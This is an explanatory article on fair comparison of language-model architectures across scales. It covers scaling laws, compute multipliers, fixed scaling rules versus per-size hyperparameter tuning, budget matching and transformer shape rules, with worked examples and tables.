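# Comparing neural network architectures fairly across model sizes: fixed scaling rules and tuning at every size

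## Scaling curves, hyperparameters and the choice between two protocols

Researchers compare neural network designs by training each one at several sizes and plotting its prediction error, called the loss, against the computation used in training. The line through the points is a scaling curve. A design whose curve falls faster seems more promising for large models, because its lead should widen as the models grow. But the experimenter must also choose settings for each network, and the best values change with size.

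Suppose two designs, A and B, are each trained at five sizes. At the smallest size, using 10^18 arithmetic operations, both reach a loss of 2.80. At the largest, using 10^20 operations, A reaches 2.27 and B reaches 2.24, and B's curve is visibly steeper. The same plot could arise because B makes better use of computation as it grows, or because the experimenter found good settings for A on the smallest model and reused them at every larger size. In the second case, each larger A would be further from its best settings, and that could account for the whole gap of 0.03.

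The error can also make the new design look worse than it is. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) modified a standard network, which gave it a steeper scaling curve. When they trained the modified version with the standard network's settings, its loss rose by 0.0078 at a depth of eight layers, and the steeper slope across model sizes disappeared.

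Researchers use small experiments of this kind to decide which designs get a large training run. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, count fitted scaling curves among the most important tools for judging a change of architecture without training at full scale. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, note that these experiments make up most of the cost of developing a model, more than the final training run. Researchers also use the curves to estimate algorithmic progress. Some of these estimates, such as the one in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), leave changes of slope out of their main model.

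### What the experimenter has to set

A network's architecture is the set of operations it applies to its input and the way they connect. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. A loss of 2.53 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 8 per cent for the correct token. Compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), meaning single additions and multiplications, that a training run uses.

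Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Depth is the number of layers. Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token on its way from one layer to the next. In each layer several attention heads, working in parallel, bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part then processes each token separately, usually after expanding its list to four times the width. Depth, width, the number and size of the heads and the feed-forward width are the shape hyperparameters, and they fix how many parameters the model has. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the count for the usual proportions. Attention needs 4 × width² parameters per layer and the feed-forward part 8 × width², so

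N ≈ 12 × depth × width²

without the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers. A model with 8 layers and a width of 1,024 has about 100 million parameters. Doubling both dimensions gives about 800 million and leaves the aspect ratio, width divided by depth, at 128.

Training hyperparameters control how the model's parameters change during training. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text, computes how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and adjusts all the parameters a little to lower the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment, and the batch size sets how many tokens are used to compute it. Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero, warmup raises the learning rate gradually over the first steps, and the schedule lowers it again later. These settings, and the rules for changing them for different model sizes, make up the recipe.

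Training hyperparameters can need adjusting even when the network's shape stays the same. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for high-energy physicists, reports that, for a network of 6.7 million parameters, the best batch size and learning rate both rose as the training data grew a thousandfold. If settings are chosen at one budget and kept fixed at others, the results therefore mix the effect of scale with the effect of settings that are no longer optimal.

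### From size and data to a curve

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the work that produced the model Chinchilla, described the final loss of a transformer with N parameters, trained on D tokens, by

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

A and B here are fitted constants, unrelated to the two designs above. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. They re-estimated the constants from data they read off a published plot, and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. For a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, these values give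 a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530.

The compute for such a run is

C ≈ 6ND

because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, and working out the corrections costs about twice as much again. The example therefore uses 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs. The same budget could pay for a larger model and fewer tokens, or the reverse. An IsoFLOP sweep tries these alternatives: the experimenter fixes C, trains models of several sizes, and gives each one D = C/(6N) tokens. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a sweep at 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs should come out like this:

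| Parameters | Tokens | Model penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion | 80 billion | 0.578 | 0.214 | 2.610 |
| 0.5 billion | 40 billion | 0.455 | 0.276 | 2.548 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 2 billion | 10 billion | 0.281 | 0.458 | 2.556 |
| 4 billion | 5 billion | 0.221 | 0.591 | 2.628 |

The losses form a U because small models lack capacity and large ones train on too little data. The lowest point, here at about 0.94 billion parameters, is the compute-optimal size. Hoffmann and colleagues ran sweeps at nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, found a clear minimum, and fitted a parabola to each sweep to locate it. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how the minimum moves towards larger models as the budget grows. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan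 and colleagues had put most of the extra compute into parameters. Later work traced this disagreement partly to tuning.

The best ratio of training tokens to parameters can differ between architectures. Chen and colleagues found it to be about 5 tokens per parameter for their standard transformer and 7 to 8 for variants that add layers during training. Training both designs with the same number of parameters and tokens would have put at least one of them off its best ratio.

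Joining the bottoms of the valleys gives the compute-optimal frontier,

L(C) = E + A(C/C0)^-g

where C0 is a reference budget, A is now the reducible loss (the part above E) at that budget, and g is the scaling exponent. The exponent follows from the earlier formula. Minimising L(N, D) with C held fixed makes the best N grow as C^(b/(a+b)), and both penalties then shrink as C^(-ab/(a+b)), so g = ab/(a+b). Besiroglu and colleagues' constants give g = 0.178, which means that ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. If the experimenter subtracts E and plots the rest on logarithmic axes, the frontier is a straight line with slope -g. In the opening case, with a floor of 1.80, B's reducible loss falls from 1.00 to 0.44 over a hundredfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.178. A's falls from 1.00 to 0.47, an exponent of 0.164.

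### Constant gains and exponent gains

A gap of 0.03 nats is hard to judge by itself. Researchers usually translate it into a compute multiplier: the compute that the reference architecture needs to reach some loss, divided by the compute that the new architecture needs to reach the same loss. Turning the frontier formula round, an architecture needs

C = C0 × (A/(L - E))^(1/g)

to reach loss L. Design A spent 10^20 FLOPs to get to 2.27, and B would get there with about 0.69 × 10^20, so the multiplier of B over A at that loss is about 1.45.

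When two architectures share the same E and g, dividing one requirement by the other cancels L, and the multiplier is the same at every loss. This is a constant improvement. When g differs, L stays in the ratio and the multiplier changes with scale. Suppose the reference has a reducible loss of 1.00 at 10^18 FLOPs and an exponent of 0.20. One rival starts 5 per cent lower, at 0.95, with the same exponent. Another starts level with the reference but has an exponent of 0.21. Their multipliers over the reference are:

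| Compute of the reference | Rival with the better constant | Rival with the better exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| 10^19 | 1.29 | 1.12 |
| 10^20 | 1.29 | 1.25 |
| 10^22 | 1.29 | 1.55 |
| 10^25 | 1.29 | 2.15 |

If the scaling ladder (the series of models trained at increasing budgets) stopped at 10^20 FLOPs, the architecture with the better constant would have the lower loss at every budget tested. Beyond about 2 × 10^20 FLOPs, the order reverses. The exponents in this table differ by only 0.01. In the opening case, a 0.03 difference in loss at the top of the ladder was enough to produce a larger gap, 0.014.

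Some measured multipliers stay constant with scale, and others grow. Chen and colleagues got a constant multiplier of about 1.08 from making a standard transformer deeper for its width. They also tested a modification that rescales the signal between groups of layers and adds an earlier signal back in. Its multiplier rose from 1.12 at 10^18 FLOPs to 1.25 at 10^20, and the multiplier for a version that also added layers partway through training rose from 1.30 to 1.55. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect from comparing transformers with the LSTM, an older design that processes tokens one after another. The transformer's multiplier was 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 at a reducible loss of 2.5. The paper found almost no difference in exponent between a current transformer and one without several refinements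 introduced since 2017. All its models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the results provide little direct evidence about large models.

The pattern is often less clear. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) introduces a design that sends each token through only part of the network, and estimates that an ordinary transformer needs 3.1, 3.2, 4.1 and 4.1 times as much compute to match it at four increasing sizes. Against a mixture-of-experts transformer, which also uses only some of its parameters for each token, the figures are 1.17, 1.13, 1.29 and 1.22. This second series could be flat or gently rising, and random variation between runs makes it harder to tell which. Choshen and colleagues estimate that runs differing only in their random starting values can vary by up to 4 per cent in loss, although two such runs of the new design in *Nested Sparsity*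 came within 0.004 nats of each other.

Researchers disagree about whether architecture changes scaling exponents. Chen and colleagues present their result as contrary to conventional wisdom, while *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fixes the frontier exponent at 1/6 and compares only the constants. An exponent of 1/6 fits seven compute-optimal points from the Chinchilla data almost perfectly (R² = 0.9995), but those points all come from one family of transformers, so the fit cannot show that a different architecture would have the same exponent.

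### Two ways to choose the settings

*How to scale your HEP ML models* defines the target of a fair comparison as two nested minimizations. The inner one finds the lowest loss over learning rate and batch size for each pair of model size and token count. The outer one finds the lowest of those losses among all pairs that use compute C. If the model's shape is also optimized, the result is the tuned frontier, which is the lowest loss an architecture can reach at each compute budget with every free hyperparameter at its best value. The loss of any actual recipe is on or above this frontier, and the distance above it is the recipe's excess loss. In the opening case, the 0.03 difference in loss may be the gap between two tuned frontiers, or it may be A's excess loss.

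One protocol uses a one-parameter family, a set of models in which a single number determines every other hyperparameter. In Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), an open-source program for training small language models, that number is depth. The user chooses the number of layers, such as 12 or 24, and the code calculates the width, the number of heads, the learning-rate adjustments, the weight decay and the length of training. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) starts from the width d instead. The feed-forward width is 4d, the number of heads is d/128, and a formula gives the depth. The experimenters tuned the learning rates once, on a model of 156 million parameters, and rescaled them by rule for each run's batch size and token count. To compare two architectures this way, the experimenter writes a rule for each and trains one model of each architecture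 at each size, so five sizes take ten runs after the initial tuning.

The other protocol is per-size tuning. At every model size or budget, the experimenter trains many versions of the same architecture with different hyperparameters and keeps the best. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a public platform for testing architectures, takes the candidates from a grid. It uses five budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs, and its most thorough setting combines four to six model sizes per budget with an example grid of four learning rates by four batch sizes, for a total of 320 to 480 runs per architecture. Lourie and colleagues choose candidates at random instead, and fit their most accurate curves to searches of 256 configurations at each size, starting with models of 4 million parameters. With either method, the curve passes through the best losses found, and the best hyperparameters can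 change from one size to the next without following a formula.

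## Deciding what the comparison is meant to show

The two protocols can rank the same pair of architectures differently even if nobody has made a mistake, because they estimate different quantities. Per-size tuning aims at the tuned frontier. A fixed rule gives the loss of an architecture together with its recipe, including whatever the recipe wastes. For an architecture A trained under a rule with compute C,

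L_A(C) = F_A(C) + d_A(C)

where F_A is the tuned frontier and d_A, which is never negative, is the excess loss. Subtracting the same expression for B gives

L_A - L_B = (F_A - F_B) + (d_A - d_B)

The first bracket is the difference between the architectures, and the second is the difference in how well their recipes suit them. A comparison under fixed rules is therefore fair to the architectures only if d_A(C) = d_B(C) at every budget tested, though neither has to be zero. If both recipes in the opening case added 0.02 nats to the loss, the 0.03-nat gap between A and B would still equal the gap between their frontiers.

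Wang and colleagues fitted this decomposition to two language-model designs, and their formulas give an idea of the sizes involved. One design, Qwen3.5, replaces three of every four attention layers with a cheaper kind of layer. The other, OLMo3, limits three of every four to nearby tokens. With the batch size at its best value, the excess loss from a wrong learning rate is

d = 2h × [cosh(ln(rate / best rate)) - 1]

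where cosh x = (e^x + e^-x)/2 and h describes how sharply the loss rises. For a model that uses 10^10 FLOPs per token and trains on 10^10 tokens, h comes to about 0.012 for Qwen3.5 and 0.014 for OLMo3. A learning rate wrong by a factor of two then costs 0.006 or 0.007 nats. A factor of four costs about 0.03, as much as the whole gap in the opening case. But the formulas put the two best learning rates very close together, at about 0.0011 and 0.0010, so one badly chosen rate would hurt both designs about equally and leave the comparison nearly intact. The danger is greater when the designs need different settings.

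A family of networks can have excess loss at every size and still follow a clean power law. *How to scale your HEP ML models* found that the best aspect ratio grew roughly with the square root of the parameter count. Widening a network at constant depth changes its aspect ratio at the same rate, so a family scaled this way can stay equally far from the best shape as it grows.

### Sharing only the budget

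The same guide extends its nested minimization to comparisons between architectures. Each architecture gets the lowest loss it can reach within a budget Q:

F_A(Q) = minimum of L_A(N, D, w/l, b, η), subject to cost_A(N, D, w/l, b) ≤ Q

Here w/l is the aspect ratio, b is the batch size and η is the learning rate. The cost doesn't depend on the learning rate, because changing it doesn't change the amount of computation. Batch size can affect the cost, since hardware often runs faster on large batches. The experimenter then compares F_A(Q) with F_B(Q). Q is the same for both, but everything inside the minimization can differ.

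Holding anything else equal can favour one side. Equal parameter counts help an architecture that does more computation per parameter. Equal token counts help one that uses more computation per token. If both architectures train for the same number of steps, the one with larger batches sees more data.

The guide gives an example from particle physics: classifying jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Adding four side tasks to the training lowered the classification loss for a given number of jets, but raised the processing time from 73 to 101 microseconds per jet. The side tasks still helped when both versions had the same compute, but the version with them did best with a larger model and fewer jets. Using the same model size for both versions could have raised the loss noticeably. In the sweep tabulated earlier, doubling the size from near its optimum raised the loss by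 0.026 nats.

### Choosing the budget

The choice of Q can reverse a ranking, as work on looped transformers shows. These models send each token through the same block of layers several times, which adds computation without adding stored parameters. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models in which the middle block ran once, twice, four times or eight times. They shortened the block as the number of passes rose, so that every model executed 20 layers per token. They then fitted

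L = E + A/(N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^a + B/D^b

where N_once is the number of parameters used once per token, N_rec is the number in the repeated block, and r is the number of passes. With φ = 1, another pass would be worth as much as a new block of layers. With φ = 0, it would be worth nothing. The fit gave φ = 0.46, so four passes make the block count as about 1.9 times its real size, for four times the computation.

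One of their examples is a looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes. It compares as follows with ordinary transformers trained on the same number of tokens:

| What the ordinary model has in common with the looped one | Its parameters | Which has the lower loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters | 410 million | Looped |
| Loss | 580 million | Neither |
| Training compute | 1 billion | Ordinary |

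A developer who must fit a model into a small memory would prefer the looped design, and one whose main cost is training would prefer the ordinary one. The ordinary design is also better on the compute-optimal frontier, where each design has its own best width and token count and the four-pass models trailed by 0.05 to 0.08 nats. *Parcae* (2026) compares models with equal parameters and data, and reports that its looped models beat transformers of the same size and match some up to twice as large. These results are compatible because the two papers hold different quantities equal.

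The budget also affects which kind of looping works best. In *How to Loop Your Transformer*, Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) found that repeating the whole stack of layers generally gave the best results for a given number of parameters, but repeating only a middle block made better use of training compute when it was scarce.

An experiment can sometimes match several budgets at once. *SMELT* (2026) does this with mixture-of-experts transformers, in which extra experts add stored parameters but hardly any computation per token. In one configuration, the middle 6 of 12 layers run twice. To offset the extra computation, the experimenters reduced the width from 1,280 to 1,056, then restored the parameter count by raising the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288. They also matched the memory that a model needs during generation to store results from earlier tokens. With these budgets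 matched, looping saved 7 to 10 per cent of training compute at 10^20 FLOPs and 15 to 18 per cent at 10^21, though the uncertainty is large (8 to 28 per cent for the 18 per cent estimate). Much of the disadvantage that Schwethelm and colleagues measured may therefore come from their looped models having fewer parameters, rather than from repetition.

Training FLOPs are the usual budget because they do not depend on the machine. GPU-hours are closer to what a laboratory pays for, but they also depend on the quality of the software. In *How to scale your HEP ML models*, compiling the training program let the same network take 1.7 times as many steps per GPU-hour. Deeper networks also took longer than shallow ones for the same number of FLOPs. A new architecture without optimized code can therefore win a comparison at equal FLOPs but lose one at equal GPU-hours, and the gap may close once someone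 writes that code. The time and compute needed to use the trained model also matter. Ekbote and colleagues point out that ordinary looping slows generation in proportion to the number of passes, because each pass must wait for the one before it.

### What has to stay the same

Wang and colleagues require both architectures to use the same training data, tokenizer and validation data, whatever the budget. They also compare runs only at the end of the learning-rate schedule, because rankings can reverse as the learning rate falls.

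The tokenizer matters because loss is an average per token, and tokenizers cut text into pieces of different lengths. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.53 nats with tokens that average 4.4 bytes, and another has a loss of 2.40 with tokens that average 4.0 bytes. Dividing each loss by ln 2 and by the bytes per token gives 0.83 and 0.87 bits per byte, so the model with the higher loss per token predicts the text better. If the tokenizers must differ, the comparison should use bits per byte.

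The mix of validation text also affects the result. At 10^21 FLOPs, the looped design in *SMELT* saved about 20 per cent of training compute on code and 15 per cent on web pages, so a validation set with more code would have made the same architecture look better.

Finally, both sides need the same convention for counting FLOPs. The formula C ≈ 6ND omits the computation attention uses to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text, so it underestimates the compute used by designs that rely heavily on attention. The count should also include small components. Schwethelm and colleagues used an extra layer to feed the original input back in before each pass, and with eight passes it added 6.7 per cent to the computation. Omitting it would have caused an error about as large as the smallest saving reported in *SMELT*. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting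 parameters and got a reasonable scaling law from each, but they used one convention at a time. Mixing conventions between architectures would add a spurious compute multiplier.

### When equal loss means equal capability

All of this assumes that a lower loss makes a better model. The best support comes from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 6,000 saved models to study how loss on general text relates to loss on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the training data changed the relationship substantially, but replacing a transformer with Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention, barely changed it. This suggests that two architectures trained on the same data to the same loss should do about equally well on tests. Lourie and colleagues build their method on this correspondence and recommend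 checking it on a few easy tasks.

*SMELT* provides a partial counterexample. It used 96 measurements of ordinary models to fit a curve predicting test score from validation loss. Its looped models scored on average 0.9 percentage points above this curve on a suite of 22 tasks and 1.3 points above it on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On the 22 tasks, the excess grew from 0.5 points for the smallest models to 1.2 for the largest. These effects are small, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues claimed only that architecture has limited influence. They also trained their own models at only about 420 million parameters, where an effect that grows with size would be harder to see.

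Averages can also hide differences between tasks. *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026) compares transformers with hybrids, which combine attention with layers that keep a running summary. With reasoning text enabled, the hybrid was more robust at following a long chain of updates, and the transformer at looking up several separate facts. *Retrievit* (2026) warns that researchers who choose hybrids by loss may overlook how well the models recall details. Loss is still the best main measure for a scaling comparison, since it varies smoothly and gives a signal even in small models. But when the architectures handle memory differently, the experimenter should also test recall in models with equal loss.

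### Scientific, nuisance and fixed hyperparameters

Once the budget and the measure are settled, the experimenter has to decide which settings to search. *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, 2023), in its chapter *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, sorts hyperparameters by their role in a given experiment. A scientific hyperparameter is the one whose effect the experimenter wants to measure. Nuisance hyperparameters need tuning separately for each value of the scientific one, or the comparison is unfair. Fixed hyperparameters keep one value throughout, so the conclusions may not hold for other values.

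In a comparison of architectures, the architecture is the scientific choice and the learning rate is almost always a nuisance. Google makes the same point about depth, saying that networks with different numbers of layers can be compared fairly only if the learning rate is tuned separately for each. The number of attention heads is often fixed indirectly. *How to scale your HEP ML models* gives every head a size of 32, so the number of heads grows with the width. This is reasonable if both architectures use attention in the same way. If the new design changes the attention mechanism, the best head size may change too, and head size then becomes a nuisance.

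Depth can play any of the roles. It is scientific if the question is whether deeper networks are better. In a one-parameter family indexed by depth, it sets the size of the model. In the nested minimization it is a nuisance, but unlike the learning rate it changes the cost of the model, so the experimenter has to adjust other dimensions to stay within the budget. *SMELT* reports such a search for its looped design and the ordinary one, with compute per token, stored parameters and generation memory all closely matched:

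| Layers executed per token | Loss of ordinary design | Loss of looped design |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.9445 | 1.9591 |
| 15 | 1.9457 | 1.9389 |
| 18 | 1.9542 | 1.9257 |

If a rule had set both designs to 12 executed layers, the ordinary design would have led by 0.015 nats. At 18 layers, the looped design would have led by 0.029 nats. When each design uses its best depth, the looped design leads by 0.019 nats. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could partly be chance, but the best depths are clearly different.

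Some hyperparameters exist in only one of the architectures, such as the number of passes in a looped model. Google calls these conditional hyperparameters and warns that two with the same name may not be equivalent. For example, the best learning rate ranges for two optimizers can differ by orders of magnitude. Likewise, giving both architectures the same range of learning rates may not be fair.

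Treating every setting as a nuisance may spread the search over too many settings to tune any of them well. Google advises fixing a setting when the resulting caveat is less troublesome than tuning it. The more strongly a setting interacts with the scientific choice, the more harmful it is to fix. A one-parameter family is a compromise, but its formula then becomes part of what the experiment compares.

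### The case for each protocol

A fixed rule is easy to reproduce. Another group can read the formula, train the same models and check the curve without repeating a search whose outcome depended partly on luck. Writing the rule down before seeing any results also leaves experimenters less room to tune the favoured design harder. A fixed rule also saves compute. Wang and colleagues used about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOPs to find settings for a single model with a billion parameters, 11 times the compute needed to train it once with the chosen recipe.

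Using fixed rules is also close to how developers train large models. They can't afford hundreds of trial runs at the largest size, so they have to choose the settings from smaller experiments. A developer choosing between two complete recipes wants to know which will give the lower loss when scaled up by its own rule, and a comparison under fixed rules measures that. An architecture that performs very well only when its settings are tuned again at every size may be of little use to them.

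Per-size tuning is better for claims about the architecture itself, because it removes the confounder d_A - d_B. This matters most when one design is new and the other has been tuned for years.

A tuned frontier still depends on hyperparameter choices, because the "best" loss is only the best within the space searched. *How to scale your HEP ML models* describes its frontier as a property of the architecture rather than of hyperparameter choices, yet it keeps the optimizer, the shape of the learning-rate schedule and the head size constant. Adding any of these to the search could lower the frontier, and might lower it more for one architecture than for the other.

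But the comparison does not need the absolute minimum. If both searches end within 0.005 nats of their true frontiers, the measured difference between the architectures is off by at most 0.005 nats, which is too little to erase a gap of 0.03. Google treats a best value near the edge of its range as a sign that the search may have fallen short, and recommends widening the range and searching again. If the gap between the architectures stays the same as the ranges widen, the objection is much weaker.

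The difficulty of tuning can itself be a finding. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that place the layers that rescale their internal numbers before each main operation (pre-norm) with transformers that place them after it (post-norm). They searched up to 512 configurations per size for post-norm and 128 for pre-norm. Both searches seemed to get near the optimum, but good settings were rarer for post-norm. They recommended pre-norm partly for that reason, arguing that an architecture with a better frontier is the worse choice in practice if nobody can find the settings that reach it.

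## Choosing a rule that links depth, width and heads

A one-parameter family needs a formula that turns its single number into a complete network. The shape comes first because it determines the parameter count and therefore most of the training compute. In Karpathy's *nanochat*, the single number is depth. According to the nanochat documentation, width is 64 times depth, every attention head has size 128 (it works with 128 numbers per token), and the number of heads is the width divided by 128.

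Putting width = 64 × depth into the parameter formula gives

N ≈ 12 × depth × (64 × depth)² ≈ 49,000 × depth³

so doubling the depth multiplies the parameter count by eight:

| Depth | Width | Heads | Parameters in the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 384 | 3 | 11 million |
| 8 | 512 | 4 | 25 million |
| 12 | 768 | 6 | 85 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 8 | 201 million |
| 24 | 1,536 | 12 | 680 million |

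These counts leave out the tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers and back. The output table has one row for each of 32,768 possible tokens, which adds 25 million parameters at depth 12 and 50 million at depth 24. nanochat counts the output table, but not the input table, when it calculates how long to train. It trains on 10.5 tokens per counted parameter, or about 1.2 billion tokens at depth 12 and 7.7 billion at depth 24. Raising the depth from 12 to 24 therefore multiplies the training compute by about 44.

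The choice of what to count can greatly affect a comparison. *nanochat d24*, a version for a single consumer graphics card, has 24 layers, a width of 1,536 and 12 heads, as the rule prescribes. It also has about 604 million parameters in extra lookup tables called value embeddings, which nearly double the model's size on disk but add almost no computation. Matching it with another architecture by total parameters would therefore give the other architecture far more computation per token.

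Karpathy accepts a change to nanochat only if it works at every depth. This guards against changes that help at one size but hurt at others. The test also favours changes that suit an aspect ratio of 64. A design that needs a deeper, narrower network could fail even if it would be better under a rule chosen for it.

### Other ways to spend new parameters

Suppose an experimenter wants to make the 12-layer model, which has width 768, eight times as large. Keeping the aspect ratio fixed gives 24 layers of width 1,536. Widening alone gives 12 layers of width 2,172 and an aspect ratio of 181. Adding only layers gives 96 layers and an aspect ratio of 8.

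Widening alone is the simplest rule to run, since the number of layers never changes and the experimenter doesn't need to adjust the training settings for depth. A fixed aspect ratio keeps the proportions of the small model. Compound scaling is more general, and comes from EfficientNet, a 2019 family of image-recognition networks by Tan and Le. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) describes EfficientNet as balancing depth, width and image resolution. Each step up in size multiplies each of the three by its own constant factor.

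A language model has no image resolution, so two factors are enough. If each step multiplies depth by α and width by β, then N doubles per step when α × β² = 2. Setting both factors to 1.26 keeps the aspect ratio fixed. With α = 1 and β = 1.41, only the width grows. With α = 1.15 and β = 1.32, both grow, but width grows faster.

All of these rules make the aspect ratio grow as some power s of the parameter count. Since N ≈ 12 × depth³ × (aspect ratio)², the other two dimensions follow:

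depth grows as N^((1 - 2s)/3), and width grows as N^((1 + s)/3)

With a fixed aspect ratio, s = 0 and both depth and width grow as the cube root of N. Increasing only the width gives s = 1/2. These formulas let readers compare findings that papers express in different ways.

### Heads and rounding

The width of a standard attention layer is the number of heads times the head size. A width of 1,536 can be split into 12 heads of 128 or 24 heads of 64. The layer has 4 × width² parameters either way, so a plot against parameters or compute doesn't show which split the experimenter chose.

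Most families, including nanochat and the one in *How to scale your HEP ML models*, fix the head size and let the number of heads grow. Software can limit the choice of head size. *Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025), a set of transformers built for studying model shape, uses a head size of 128 because the attention code supported heads no larger than 256 and the researchers wanted more than one head even at the smallest width, 256. They also required an even number of heads, so every width had to be a multiple of 256.

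Fixing the number of heads instead makes the head size depend on the width, which complicates experiments on shape. With 16 heads, a network of width 384 has heads of 24 numbers, and one of width 1,536 has heads of 96. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 16 heads in all its smaller models. The head size fell from 76 to 40 as the models went from 16 wide layers to 70 narrow ones, so the results combine the effects of depth and smaller heads.

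Rounding the width to a whole number of heads causes trouble mainly in small models. In nanochat, it makes the width half a head too large or too small at every odd depth. At depth 13, the rule gives a width of 832, or six and a half heads, so the code has to use 768 or 896. The model then has 92 or 125 million parameters in its layers instead of 108 million. The error in this count is −36 or +44 per cent at depth 5 and about 8 per cent either way at depth 25. nanochat's own scaling experiments avoid the problem by using only even depths, from 8 to 20.

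If rounding is unavoidable, the experimenter should calculate parameters and compute from the dimensions actually used, because even small mismatches can matter. One of the shapes in *DepthBench* has 2.1 per cent more parameters than the 405-million-parameter reference model. Using Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, that difference lowers the predicted loss by about 0.004 nats.

### The best shape for a transformer

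Early results suggested that shape hardly matters. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that a wide range of aspect ratios came close to the lowest loss, with the best at about 100. Many later language models kept roughly that ratio at every size. Also in 2020, Levine, Wies and colleagues proposed a theory in *The Depth-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*. According to McLeish and colleagues, it implies that the best depth of a large model grows only with the logarithm of its width, so each doubling of the width adds a constant number of layers. Hoffmann and colleagues made their models shallower than the theory's optimum because shallow models ran faster on their hardware.

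The best ratio also depends on the data. Henighan and colleagues (2020) found a different optimum for each type of data, including about 55 for mathematics. In *Getting ViT in Shape*, Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues (2023) fitted scaling laws to the width and depth of vision transformers and used them to design SoViT, a fairly small model that competed with much larger ones. A good shape can therefore help a lot, but a ratio that works for text may not work for other data.

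There was long no theoretical reason to keep the ratio fixed. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) notes that existing theory could not justify the practice as compute-optimal. *Neural Scaling Universality* now offers a possible justification. It describes the part of the loss that depends on model size as

c_w/width + c_d/depth

where c_w and c_d are constants for a given architecture and dataset. Minimizing this with N held fixed gives a best aspect ratio of c_w/(2c_d), which is the same at every size. For the Chinchilla models it comes to about 64, the ratio that nanochat uses. The paper estimates that any ratio between 20 and 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5 per cent.

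That may be negligible to someone designing a single model, but it can matter in a comparison. At a fixed parameter count, an aspect ratio r times the best multiplies the size-dependent loss by

(2/3) × r^(-1/3) + (1/3) × r^(2/3)

In the opening case, design B has a reducible loss of 0.44 nats at the end of the ladder. If half of that depends on model size, a ratio twice the best raises the loss by 0.013 nats, and a ratio four times the best raises it by 0.057, which is more than the gap between A and B. A ratio within a factor of 1.5 of the best raises it by at most about 0.004.

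### Does the best ratio change with size?

Experiments that vary both dimensions mostly find that larger models should be relatively wider. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, trained transformers of seven to ten shapes at each of three sizes, with 20 tokens per parameter. These were the best shapes:

| Parameters in the layers | Layers | Width | Best aspect ratio | Nearest ratios tested |
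|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 16 | 512 | 32 | 14 and 64 |
| 300 million | 24 | 1,024 | 43 | 23 and 80 |
| 1.5 billion | 32 | 1,984 | 62 | 29 and 146 |

Between the smallest and largest models, the best ratio grows as about N^0.19. But the tested shapes are far apart, so the true optimum at each size could be anywhere between the neighbouring ratios. A constant ratio of about 45 would also fit all three rows.

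The same experiments show that training settings can distort a study of shape. Dey and colleagues compared μP, which adjusts the learning rate and other settings for width, with their own CompleteP, which also adjusts them for depth. At 1.5 billion parameters, going from 32 layers to 179 raised the loss by 0.084 nats under μP and by 0.044 under CompleteP. About half of the increase under μP therefore came from settings that were not adjusted for depth. Dey and colleagues suspect that the same problem affected the study by Kaplan and colleagues, who also trained every model on the same number of tokens.

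With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants for the size of the model penalty, the formula in *Neural Scaling Universality* predicts a rise of about 0.2 nats for the 179-layer model, well above even the 0.084. The formula seems to overstate how much extreme depth raises the loss, so the tolerances calculated from it are probably narrower than necessary on the deep side.

With CompleteP, width-to-depth ratios as low as 12 stayed within 1 per cent of the best loss at 1.5 billion parameters, whereas μP needed a ratio of at least 39. One per cent of that loss is 0.023 nats. A model designer might ignore a difference that small, but it is again large enough to hide most of a 0.03-nat difference between architectures.

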